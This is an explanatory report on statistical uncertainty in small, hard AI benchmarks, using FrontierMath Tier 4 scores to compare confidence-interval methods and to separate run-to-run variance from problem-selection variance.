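# Statistical uncertainty in small, hard benchmarks of expert problems

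## What a score on a few dozen expert problems measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers test AI models, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Some of the hardest benchmarks have only a few dozen problems, because each one takes a specialist days or weeks to write and check. Developers quote these scores to a tenth of a percentage point, and news reports rank models by them, even though one more right or wrong answer changes a score by two points or more. How much to trust such a score depends on what one uses it to estimate.

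The main example is FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath collection of mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems. After a review for errors, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026, which has 43.

### How FrontierMath Tier 4 works

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the original collection of hundreds of unpublished problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians. No model tested could solve more than 2% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* defines the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones fit for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

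The model receives a problem statement, reasons about it, and can run Python code as it works. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, and a script checks this against the stored answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* caps each attempt at one million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and forces the model to answer once it has used 660,000. A correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, even if the reasoning was sound except for an arithmetic slip at the end.

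Blind guessing adds almost nothing to the score. Besiroglu and colleagues asked for large numbers or complicated mathematical objects as answers, so that someone who had not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the right one. A pure guesser would expect less than half a point on 48 such problems, compared with 12 points on 48 multiple-choice questions with four options (author's arithmetic).

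The script checks only the final answer, so a Tier 4 score can include informed guesses. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that models had solved three Tier 4 problems between them at launch, but that those solutions relied on correct assumptions the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem to be solved, told the outlet that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas the solution from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, came close to his own. By contrast, Epoch AI's separate set of 68 open problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős requires complete proofs that a computer can verify, and Astra solved two.

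An attempt can also score zero because of a technical failure rather than a wrong answer. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 attempts. Epoch AI scored those attempts anyway, and they would generally count as wrong. Grok 4 was credited with one problem, for a score of 2%. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts also failed for technical reasons and were marked wrong, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

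### Why the set stays small

The obvious remedy for a short test is to add problems, but writing them takes a lot of the authors' time. Most of the Tier 4 authors are professors and postdoctoral researchers. According to 量子位, each took a question from their own field, researched it for several weeks, and turned the result into a problem with a checkable answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the problems can also take experts weeks to solve.

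The closest available figure to a price per problem is the $7,500 reward offered at a 2025 meeting where mathematicians wrote problems for Tier 4. Authors earned it for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, Scientific American reported that June in *Inside the Secret Meeting Where Mathematicians Struggled to Outsmart AI*. For the original FrontierMath, which preceded Tier 4, there is only an outsider's estimate. A LessWrong commenter called flying buttress used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate pay of $300 to $1,000 per problem and a total project cost of $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate assumed about a thousand problems, but the base set has 300, so the total is probably too high. The Tier 4 reward was seven and a half times the top of that pay range (author's arithmetic), which is less surprising given that a single problem can take weeks of a professor's time.

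Reviewing the problems also takes experts' time. In the original collection, a second mathematician had to verify that each problem was correct and unambiguous, rate its difficulty and look for ways to guess the answer. Few people know a given area of research-level mathematics well enough to do this. Even so, the 2026 review led Epoch AI to correct twelve Tier 4 problems and drop seven.

The problems also have to be kept secret. A problem that appears on the open web can end up in a model's training data, and a right answer may then show only that the model was trained on the problem. Epoch AI has published two Tier 4 problems as samples and leaves both out of its scores. It can't freely circulate the others for checking. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes an agreement that requires Epoch AI to get OpenAI's written permission before showing anyone else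 the questions and answers that OpenAI commissioned. This secrecy also makes faulty problems slow to replace. Epoch AI dropped the seven faulty Tier 4 problems in June 2026, and in mid-November the tier still had only 43 problems.

### What one problem is worth

Excluding the two public problems, the first version of Tier 4 had 48 scored problems and the second has 41. Each problem was worth 2.1 percentage points on the first version and is worth 2.4 on the second (author's arithmetic), so scores from a single pass through the set can differ only by multiples of that amount. On the 290 private problems of the original Tiers 1 to 3, each problem was worth about a third of a point.

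Knowing the step lets a reader convert a published percentage back into a count. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best Tier 4 score of 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini, which is 3 of 48 problems. 量子位's figure of "about 5%" for the same month must be a loose rounding, because two problems would give 4.2% and three give 6.3%.

The most recent record also fits the private set of 41 problems rather than the full set of 43. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, lists 97.6% for the model on the second version. One miss in 41 gives 97.56%, which rounds to 97.6%, while one miss in 43 gives 97.67%, which rounds to 97.7%. OpenAI's table also lists 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, both Anthropic models, which correspond to 36 and 30 of 41. The 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI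 model, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 41. The closest is 34, which gives 82.9%. Perhaps somebody rounded the score twice, or it is an average over several passes.

Converting percentages back into numbers of problems also clarifies small disagreements between sources. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Fable 5's score as 88%, in line with OpenAI's 87.8%, while 量子位 gives 90.2%. The difference is one problem, with 36 correct answers in one case and 37 in the other.

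### Runs, solve rates and standard errors

A run is one pass of a model through all the problems, with one attempt at each. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, on the 48 private problems twice, once by hand in the ChatGPT web app and once on Epoch AI's usual scaffold (everything that surrounds the model during the test, including the software, tools, prompt and token budget). GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (12.5%) in each run, and Epoch AI counted eight different problems solved across the two. The model therefore solved four problems both times and another four only once, two in each run (author's arithmetic).

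A model's solve rate on a problem is the probability that it solves the problem on one attempt. This rate can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated. Based on two attempts per problem, the best estimates for GPT-5 Pro are 100% on the four problems it solved twice, 50% on the four it solved once, and zero on the remaining 40. These estimates are not very reliable. A problem with a true solve rate of 20% would stay unsolved through two attempts 64% of the time, so the model may well have been capable of solving some of the 40.

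Pass@1 is the expected share of problems solved with one attempt each, which equals the average of the problems' solve rates. One run gives an estimate of it, and the average of several runs gives a better one. GPT-5 Pro's two runs together gave 12 right answers in 96 attempts, again 12.5%.

Pass@k is the expected share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. With k equal to two, GPT-5 Pro's eight problems out of 48 make 17%. The model had not become any better between the two figures; it had simply had two chances at every problem. (The comparison is a little untidy, because the web app also offered web search, so the second run did not repeat the first exactly.)

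The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the scores somebody would get by repeating the measurement many times, or roughly how far a typical score would be from their average. Epoch AI prints it next to its results. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's 19% on the first version is followed by "±6%". The score corresponds to nine problems and the standard error to almost three. GPT-5 Pro's two identical totals are not evidence of a smaller error, because four problems changed between solved and unsolved and the changes happened to cancel out.

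### These problems, or problems like these

The definition of the standard error leaves open what it means to repeat the measurement, and there are two sensible readings.

If Epoch AI ran the same model on the same 48 problems again, the scores would vary only because the model answers the same problem differently on different attempts, which statisticians call run-to-run variance. Averaging enough runs would give a nearly exact measure of how well the model does on these 48 problems with that scaffold.

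Epoch AI could instead commission 48 new problems from similar mathematicians under the same rules and test the model on those. The score would then also vary with how many of the new problems happened to suit the model. This is problem-selection variance, and rerunning the model on the old set does not reduce it. It matters to anyone who wants to know how well the model would do on other problems of the same kind. Researchers disagree about which of the two interpretations should set the error bar, but a reader who learns that a model "solves 31% of research-level problems" will almost certainly take this to mean research-level problems in general.

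Tier 4 gives a rough idea of how much a score can depend on the choice of problems. OpenAI has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 (31%). The model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 held back (50%). The later GPT-5.4 Pro showed the same pattern, with 25% and 55%, in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

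Leaked answers would have shifted the scores in the opposite direction, so the likelier explanations are luck and some difference in difficulty between the batches. Epoch AI did not consider the GPT-5.4 Pro gap statistically significant. The second model's result is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both models faced the same two batches of problems. Still, if Epoch AI had built Tier 4 from the 20 held-back problems alone, it would have announced GPT-5.2 Pro's score as 50%, and readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

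The phrase "of the same kind" is rather loose. The mathematicians who agreed to write Tier 4 problems drew on the subjects they work on, and could include only results that fit into a checkable answer. The problems are therefore not a random sample of all research-level problems, and a statistical claim about others of the same kind is a claim about more problems collected in the same way.

### Fourteen months of scores

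The best score rose from 3 problems to all but one between July 2025 and September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* confirms the count of 15 for January 2026. The author calculated the other counts in the table from the published percentages.

| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | 3 of 48 | Wolf |
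| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | OpenAI |

The rise is far too large for chance to explain, but the rows do not all use the same set of problems. The largest jump, from 38% to 88%, compares scores from before and after the set changed. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all seven of the problems that Epoch AI later removed, its 18 right answers would have been 44% of the shorter set, a gain of six points with no additional problems solved (author's arithmetic). The twelve corrected problems could have added to that gain.

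Test conditions also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold because models had begun to run out. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after trouble with timeouts. OpenAI describes the scores in its September table as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across several settings for how long the model thinks.

Epoch AI also keeps a running count of the problems that any model has solved on any attempt, which it calls "pass@the-kitchen-sink". The count was 3 at launch, 9 after the GPT-5 Pro runs and 17 of 48 in January 2026. In September 2026 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Astra's own score still includes one miss, on a problem that some model had solved on another attempt.

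## The confidence interval around a single score

The margins that Epoch AI prints beside its scores, such as "2% (±2%)" for Grok 4 and "19% (±6%)" for Gemini 3 Pro, are standard errors. Epoch AI explains on its benchmarking page that the bars in its main plot extend one standard error to either side of the score. A range of that width contains the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the normal approximation holds. A 95% confidence interval is roughly twice as wide, and intervals constructed that way would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.

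The true value is the share of all problems of this kind that the model would solve, not just of those in the benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats the benchmark's problems as a random sample from an infinite pool of such problems.

### The usual formula

Suppose the model would solve a share *p* of the stock of problems. It then has probability *p* of solving a problem drawn at random, however much the problems differ in difficulty, because *p* already averages over easy and hard ones. One result, scored 1 or 0, has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent results has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that.

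According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, approximately, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Nobody knows *p*, so the usual formula substitutes the observed score, written *p̂*:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the Wald interval or the normal approximation. For Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 9 of 48 problems, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points, which Epoch AI rounds to 6. The 95% interval runs from 7.7% to 29.8% (author's arithmetic), so the score is compatible with a true solve rate anywhere in that range.

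The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so adding problems reduces it slowly. Halving the Tier 4 standard error would take 192 problems in total, four times the current number (author's arithmetic). On the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI reports a score of 38% (±3%) for the same model.

### Near zero and near 100%

For Grok 4, which solved one problem, the formula gives an interval from −2.0% to 6.1%, even though the share of problems solved can't be negative. (The calculation ignores the attempts that technical errors spoiled.) On 48 problems, the lower end falls below zero whenever a model solves between one and three, which includes o4-mini's record of July 2025. The upper end can also exceed 100%, as with GPT-6 Astra's 40 of 41, which gives an interval from 92.8% to 102.3% (author's arithmetic).

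The interval has zero width when a model gets every problem wrong or every problem right. With no right answers, *p̂* is zero, so *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that another 48 problems could not include one that the model can solve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found both faults in real results on a 20-question test of tool use and on the 15 problems in the second 2025 paper of the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

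Cutting the interval off at 0% and 100% would hide the fault without fixing it. The formula estimates the spread from the observed score, and a score near either end makes the spread look too small. For example, a model that would solve 2% of all such problems has a 38% chance of solving none in a set of 48. Its interval is then 0% to 0%, which misses the true 2%. The other scores it is likely to get all produce intervals that contain 2%, so for this model a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 62% of the time (author's arithmetic).

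### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

The Wilson interval, from 1927, uses the same bell curve but calculates the spread differently. For every candidate value of *p*, it takes the standard error that the score would have if that value were the true one, and it keeps the value if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Is a true share of 10% compatible with Grok 4's one problem? If *p* were 10%, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and the observed 2.1% would lie 1.8 standard errors below it. So 10% stays in the interval, whereas the usual formula excludes it. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for *p* gives both ends at once. With *k* problems solved out of *n*, and *z* = 1.96:

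$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The first fraction is the score the model would have if about two solved and two failed problems were added to its results. For a model that solves one problem of 48, this fraction is 5.6% and the second term is 5.3 points, so the interval runs from 0.4% to 10.9% (author's arithmetic).

Clopper and Pearson, in 1934, did without the bell curve and worked from the exact probabilities of each possible count. The lower end is the value of *p* at which a model would solve *k* or more problems only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which it would solve *k* or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

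$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_{L}^{\,i}(1-p_{L})^{n-i}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_{U}^{\,i}(1-p_{U})^{n-i}=0.025$$

When *k* is zero, the lower end is 0%, and when *k* equals *n*, the upper end is 100%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every value of *p*, which usually makes the intervals a little wider than necessary.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of *p* was before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior is uniform, so that every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, the updated distribution is

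$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k+1)$$

and cutting 2.5% off each end leaves a 95% credible interval. The name differs because the meaning does. A credible interval contains *p* with 95% probability, given the prior. A confidence interval comes from a procedure that succeeds in 95% of repetitions, and it carries no such promise about any single result, although people often read it that way.

The table gives all four intervals for each of six results. Grok 4 solved 1 of 48 problems, GPT-5 Pro 6 of 48 and GPT-6 Astra 40 of 41. The other three scores are hypothetical. The author calculated all the values.

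| Problems solved | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 48 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 7.4% | 0 to 7.4% | 0.1 to 7.3% |
| 1 of 48 | −2.0 to 6.1% | 0.4 to 10.9% | 0.1 to 11.1% | 0.5 to 10.9% |
| 6 of 48 | 3.1 to 21.9% | 5.9 to 24.7% | 4.7 to 25.2% | 5.9 to 24.8% |
| 23 of 48 | 33.8 to 62.0% | 34.5 to 61.7% | 33.3 to 62.8% | 34.4 to 61.7% |
| 40 of 41 | 92.8 to 102.3% | 87.4 to 99.6% | 87.1 to 99.9% | 87.4 to 99.4% |
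| 41 of 41 | 100 to 100% | 91.4 to 100% | 91.4 to 100% | 91.6 to 99.9% |

For scores near the middle of the range, it hardly matters whether one uses the normal approximation or the Wilson interval. At 23 of 48, their endpoints differ by less than one percentage point. At 40 of 41, their lower endpoints differ by more than five points. OpenAI rounds this second score to 98% when it says that Astra "saturates" Tier 4. By the Wilson interval, a model that fails one in eight new problems of this kind could still have produced it.

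All the methods give wide intervals, and the differences between methods are small by comparison. GPT-5 Pro's score of 13% is compatible with anything from 6% to 25%, and near the middle of the scale the interval spans 27 percentage points. These intervals don't apply to the gap between two models, which needs a separate calculation.

When a model scores zero, the Beta interval starts just above 0%, so it excludes the possibility that the model can solve none of these problems. This happens because the interval always leaves out the bottom 2.5% of the distribution. Leaving out the top 5% instead keeps that possibility in the interval.

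### The rule of three

There is a shortcut for a score of zero that needs no software. A model that solves a share *p* of problems fails all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce a zero 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. For 48 problems, the rule gives 6.3%, and the exact solution is 6.1%. The Clopper-Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 7.4%, because that method allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which replaces the 3 with 3.7 (author's arithmetic).

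So a model with no right answers on Tier 4 may still be able to solve one such problem in sixteen. A score of zero on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3 would lower the upper limit on its solve rate to 1%. The same rule limits the failure rate after a perfect score, so a model that got 41 of 41 right could still have a failure rate of up to about 7%.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

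A formula can look sensible and still have the wrong coverage, so statisticians test intervals on simulated data, where they know the true value. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They used each method to build an interval for each of these 80,000 sets and counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy. They repeated the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

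With 100 questions, twice the size of Tier 4, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their stated level at all four sizes.

The bootstrap also failed. It draws thousands of new samples from the model's own results, with replacement, recalculates the score for each sample, and takes the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. The new samples can only contain results the model already produced, so if it solved none of 48 problems, every sample contains 48 failures and the interval is again 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval, so too few resamples can't explain the failure.

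Newer simulations support these results and add sample sizes relevant to Tier 4. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested intervals for evalstats, a software package for small evaluations that he released in September. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on his simulated right-or-wrong results. The Jeffreys interval is a Beta interval with a prior that puts more weight near 0% and 100%.

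| Method | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Jeffreys | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 95.1% |

At 50 items, the normal approximation's interval misses the true accuracy one time in eight. Arawjo's figures are a little worse than those of Bowyer and colleagues because he chose the true accuracies himself, and seven of the twelve were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. That is arguably the fairer test for a hard benchmark, where scores start near zero and end near 100%. When he drew small samples from large real benchmarks and treated the full benchmark score as the truth, the normal approximation's coverage at 50 items rose to 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for Wilson. He recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong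 results and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items.

The Wilson interval's coverage can also fall below the nominal level. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which uses the interval to test agents that operate computers, claims near-nominal coverage with as few as three attempts and success rates near 0 or 1. This somewhat overstates its coverage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of the target but fell as low as 89% with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%.

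That paper prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which puts Wilson's adjusted score into the usual formula and whose coverage never fell below 92.5% in the paper's tests. But this interval brings back the negative percentages, running from −0.6% to 11.9% for one problem of 48 (author's arithmetic). Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for someone who wants guaranteed coverage for every possible true value, though its interval is a little over two points wider at 23 of 48.

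### Objections about the prior

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately gave their method the wrong prior to address a common complaint about Bayesian intervals, that the prior is arbitrary. They calculated the intervals with a uniform prior but generated the data from accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Beta intervals were too wide, but this error shrank quickly as the number of questions grew, and their coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal approximation. The researchers also considered priors that express a real expectation about the model, which can narrow the intervals only if the expectation is right and introduce bias if it is wrong.

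A uniform prior is a strange assumption for FrontierMath, because it gives even odds that a model will solve more than half of a set that mathematicians wrote to be difficult for AI. With 48 results, though, the prior has little effect. It shifts the estimate about as much as adding one solved problem and one failed problem, which is why the Wilson and Beta columns above agree to within a few tenths of a point.

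The choice of interval method matters much more for subdivisions of a benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues note that the original FrontierMath spreads about 300 problems over 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If a model fails both problems in a category of two, the Beta interval runs from 1% to 71% (author's arithmetic), and almost all of that range comes from the prior. Two problems are too few to give a usable score for a subfield under any method.

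### What remains of the normal approximation

Miller recommends the interval that fails these tests, and he considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary evaluations because the central limit theorem already supplies the standard error. But he makes this conditional on a large number of questions, and his worked examples have between 164 and 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but they say the number of questions needed to make it safe varies from case to case. They add that the better methods take no more effort and do no worse on large sets.

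The two papers therefore disagree mainly about sets of a few dozen to a few hundred questions, where the simulations support Bowyer and colleagues. It is hard to find a reason to prefer the normal approximation for a single run on Tier 4. A reader can calculate the Wilson interval from just the published percentage and the number of questions.

Miller's approach is more flexible than the Wilson formula, which applies only to counts of right and wrong answers. The normal approximation also works for fractional scores, such as a problem's average over several attempts, and Miller extends it to problems that are not independent of each other.

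### Problems that come in groups

All the intervals so far assume independence: once *p* is known, the result on one problem carries no information about the result on another. Reading-comprehension tests break this assumption when they include several questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions on one passage contain less information than ten questions on ten passages. Miller calls such groups clusters and corrects the standard error for them. For right-or-wrong results, his formula comes to:

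$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^{2}}}{n}$$

Here *D_c* is the number of right answers in cluster *c* minus the number expected in a cluster of that size from the model's average score. Because the formula squares these gaps, clusters where the model did much better or worse than usual add the most to the standard error. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, surpluses and shortfalls within it roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the model always gets the questions in a cluster all right or all wrong, each cluster counts as one observation.

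The correction can be large. On results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems translated into many languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Tier 4 problems have no shared passages, but some may share an author or a subfield, which could make a model's results on them correlated. An author who likes a certain trick may use it twice, and a model that has learned one technique in algebraic geometry may find several problems in that area easier. But each problem took weeks of separate research, and two problems in number theory can have very little in common. Checking for correlation would require the results for each problem, labelled by author and field.

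We can still estimate how much correlated results would widen the interval. Suppose the 48 problems came from 12 subfields with four problems each, and results within a subfield had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 1.9 times as large, and the 48 problems would provide as much information as about 25 independent ones. Gemini 3 Pro's Wilson interval would widen from 10–32% to 8–38%. If instead 24 authors had written two problems each, and results on the same author's problems had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow by only a tenth (author's arithmetic). The correlations are guesses, chosen to show a bad case and a mild one.

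Whether to apply the correction depends on what "problems like these" means. If Epoch AI would write the next set with new mathematicians from other fields, the choice of mathematicians and fields adds random variation to the score, and the wider interval is right. If it would return to the same people for the same number of problems each, that source of variation disappears and the correction would overstate the uncertainty.

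Even if the labels were available, the formula would be unreliable on a set this small. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that intervals using Miller's correction still had too little coverage when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model with a separate term for each cluster reached the stated coverage at every sample size, and they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data. A Wilson interval for Tier 4 is therefore best read as the minimum uncertainty for a claim about new problems from new authors.

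## Why the same model scores differently from run to run

The intervals above do not separate run-to-run variance from problem-selection variance. Measuring run-to-run variance only requires paying for another run, but measuring problem-selection variance directly would require a new benchmark.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same problem soon diverge, and one may find an approach that the other never tries. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times on Tier 4, one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. If the model's solve rate on that problem is about 10%, about nine out of ten runs would miss it.

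Small differences between runs are more likely to change the answer when the chain of reasoning is long. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) mentions a crude model in which a problem takes a fixed number of steps and the AI has the same probability of getting each one right. With 100 steps and 99% reliability per step, an attempt succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 95% almost never (author's arithmetic). In real attempts, a mistake doesn't always lead to failure, because the AI can notice it and go back. But the AI may spend so long on a wrong idea that it reaches the token limit at which Epoch AI's scaffold forces an answer.

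Tools add variation from outside the model. A search engine can return different pages on different days, and a call to an outside service can fail or time out. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of AI agents that use tools. They counted any attempt that took more than two minutes as wrong. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly, and inconsistency between attempts made up 70% of the variance in its results. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, and inconsistency made up 37% of the variance. Some of this inconsistency may come from the grading, since another language model judged the answers, whereas a script checks the answers in Tier 4.

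Hardware can also affect a model's score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with the same settings on five computer clusters. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one small model's score, averaged over ten random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices), differed by up to 8 points between clusters, and another's by up to 6. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of four or five points between the highest and lowest of five such averages (calculated for this report). The 8-point difference therefore suggests a real hardware effect, while the 6-point difference is weak evidence for one.

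### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent but does not guarantee identical ones. Temperature controls how strongly the random choice of tokens favours likely ones, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* that larger models can vary even at zero. They add that the usual advice is to run reasoning models at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0.

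Miller has a more basic objection, which would apply even if a temperature of zero made every run identical. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The expected score is 50% and the variance of a single result is 1/4, both at the original temperature and at zero.

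The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, but its sources differ. At the normal temperature, two-thirds of it comes from the random choice of answers, so averaging many runs would reduce the total to 1/12. At temperature zero, all of it comes from which questions are on the test, so rerunning the model leaves it at 1/4, three times the minimum at the normal temperature.

Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. In Miller's other example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly range from one-third to 100%. Its expected score is 67% at the normal temperature but 75% at zero, so a test run at zero doesn't measure the model as people use it.

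Results from real models fit this argument. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. The total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from variation in the models' answers at 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower temperatures made scores on three mathematics tests more repeatable but also lower.

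When a model answers in a single token, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the run-to-run variation entirely. That can't work for Tier 4, where the model answers after a long chain of reasoning.

### How the variance divides

Call the model's solve rate on problem *i* *pᵢ*, and the average over all *n* problems *p̄*, which is pass@1. One attempt at a randomly chosen problem has variance *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), as in the usual formula. Subtracting and adding the average of the squared solve rates splits this into two parts:

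$$\bar p-\bar p^{2}=\Big(\bar p-\frac1n\sum_i p_i^2\Big)+\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i^2-\bar p^{2}\Big)$$

The left bracket is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), the variance of a single attempt at a known problem. The right bracket is the variance of the solve rates across problems. So:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{V_{\text{run}}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{V_{\text{problem}}}$$

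This is a case of the law of total variance, which both Miller and Wang use. For a single result, *V*_run is the run-to-run variance and *V*_problem is the problem-selection variance.

Two models can both average 50% but have different sources of variance. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its score has no run-to-run variance. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem does vary between runs, but it has no problem-selection variance because any other set of such problems would be equally hard for it. The standard error of a single run is the same for both models.

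Averaging over *K* runs divides the run-to-run part by *K* and leaves the other part alone:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{problem}}}{n}+\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{nK}}$$

The benefit of more runs shrinks quickly in Miller's first example, where the solve rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On 48 such problems, the standard error is 7.2 points with one run, 5.1 with four and 4.6 with ten. It never falls below 4.2, however many runs there are (author's arithmetic).

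With *K* equal to one, the formula reduces to the usual standard error, so the intervals in the previous section already include run-to-run variance. Adding a separate margin for it would count it twice.

Another mistake is to count repeated answers as extra problems. In the same example, 64 runs on 48 problems would give 3,072 answers, and putting that number into the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points. The correct figure is 4.2 points for problems of this kind in general, and 0.7 for these particular 48 problems, where only run-to-run variation matters (author's arithmetic). Miller warns against this pooling. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula for their confidence intervals, although they reject pooling when estimating the variance components.

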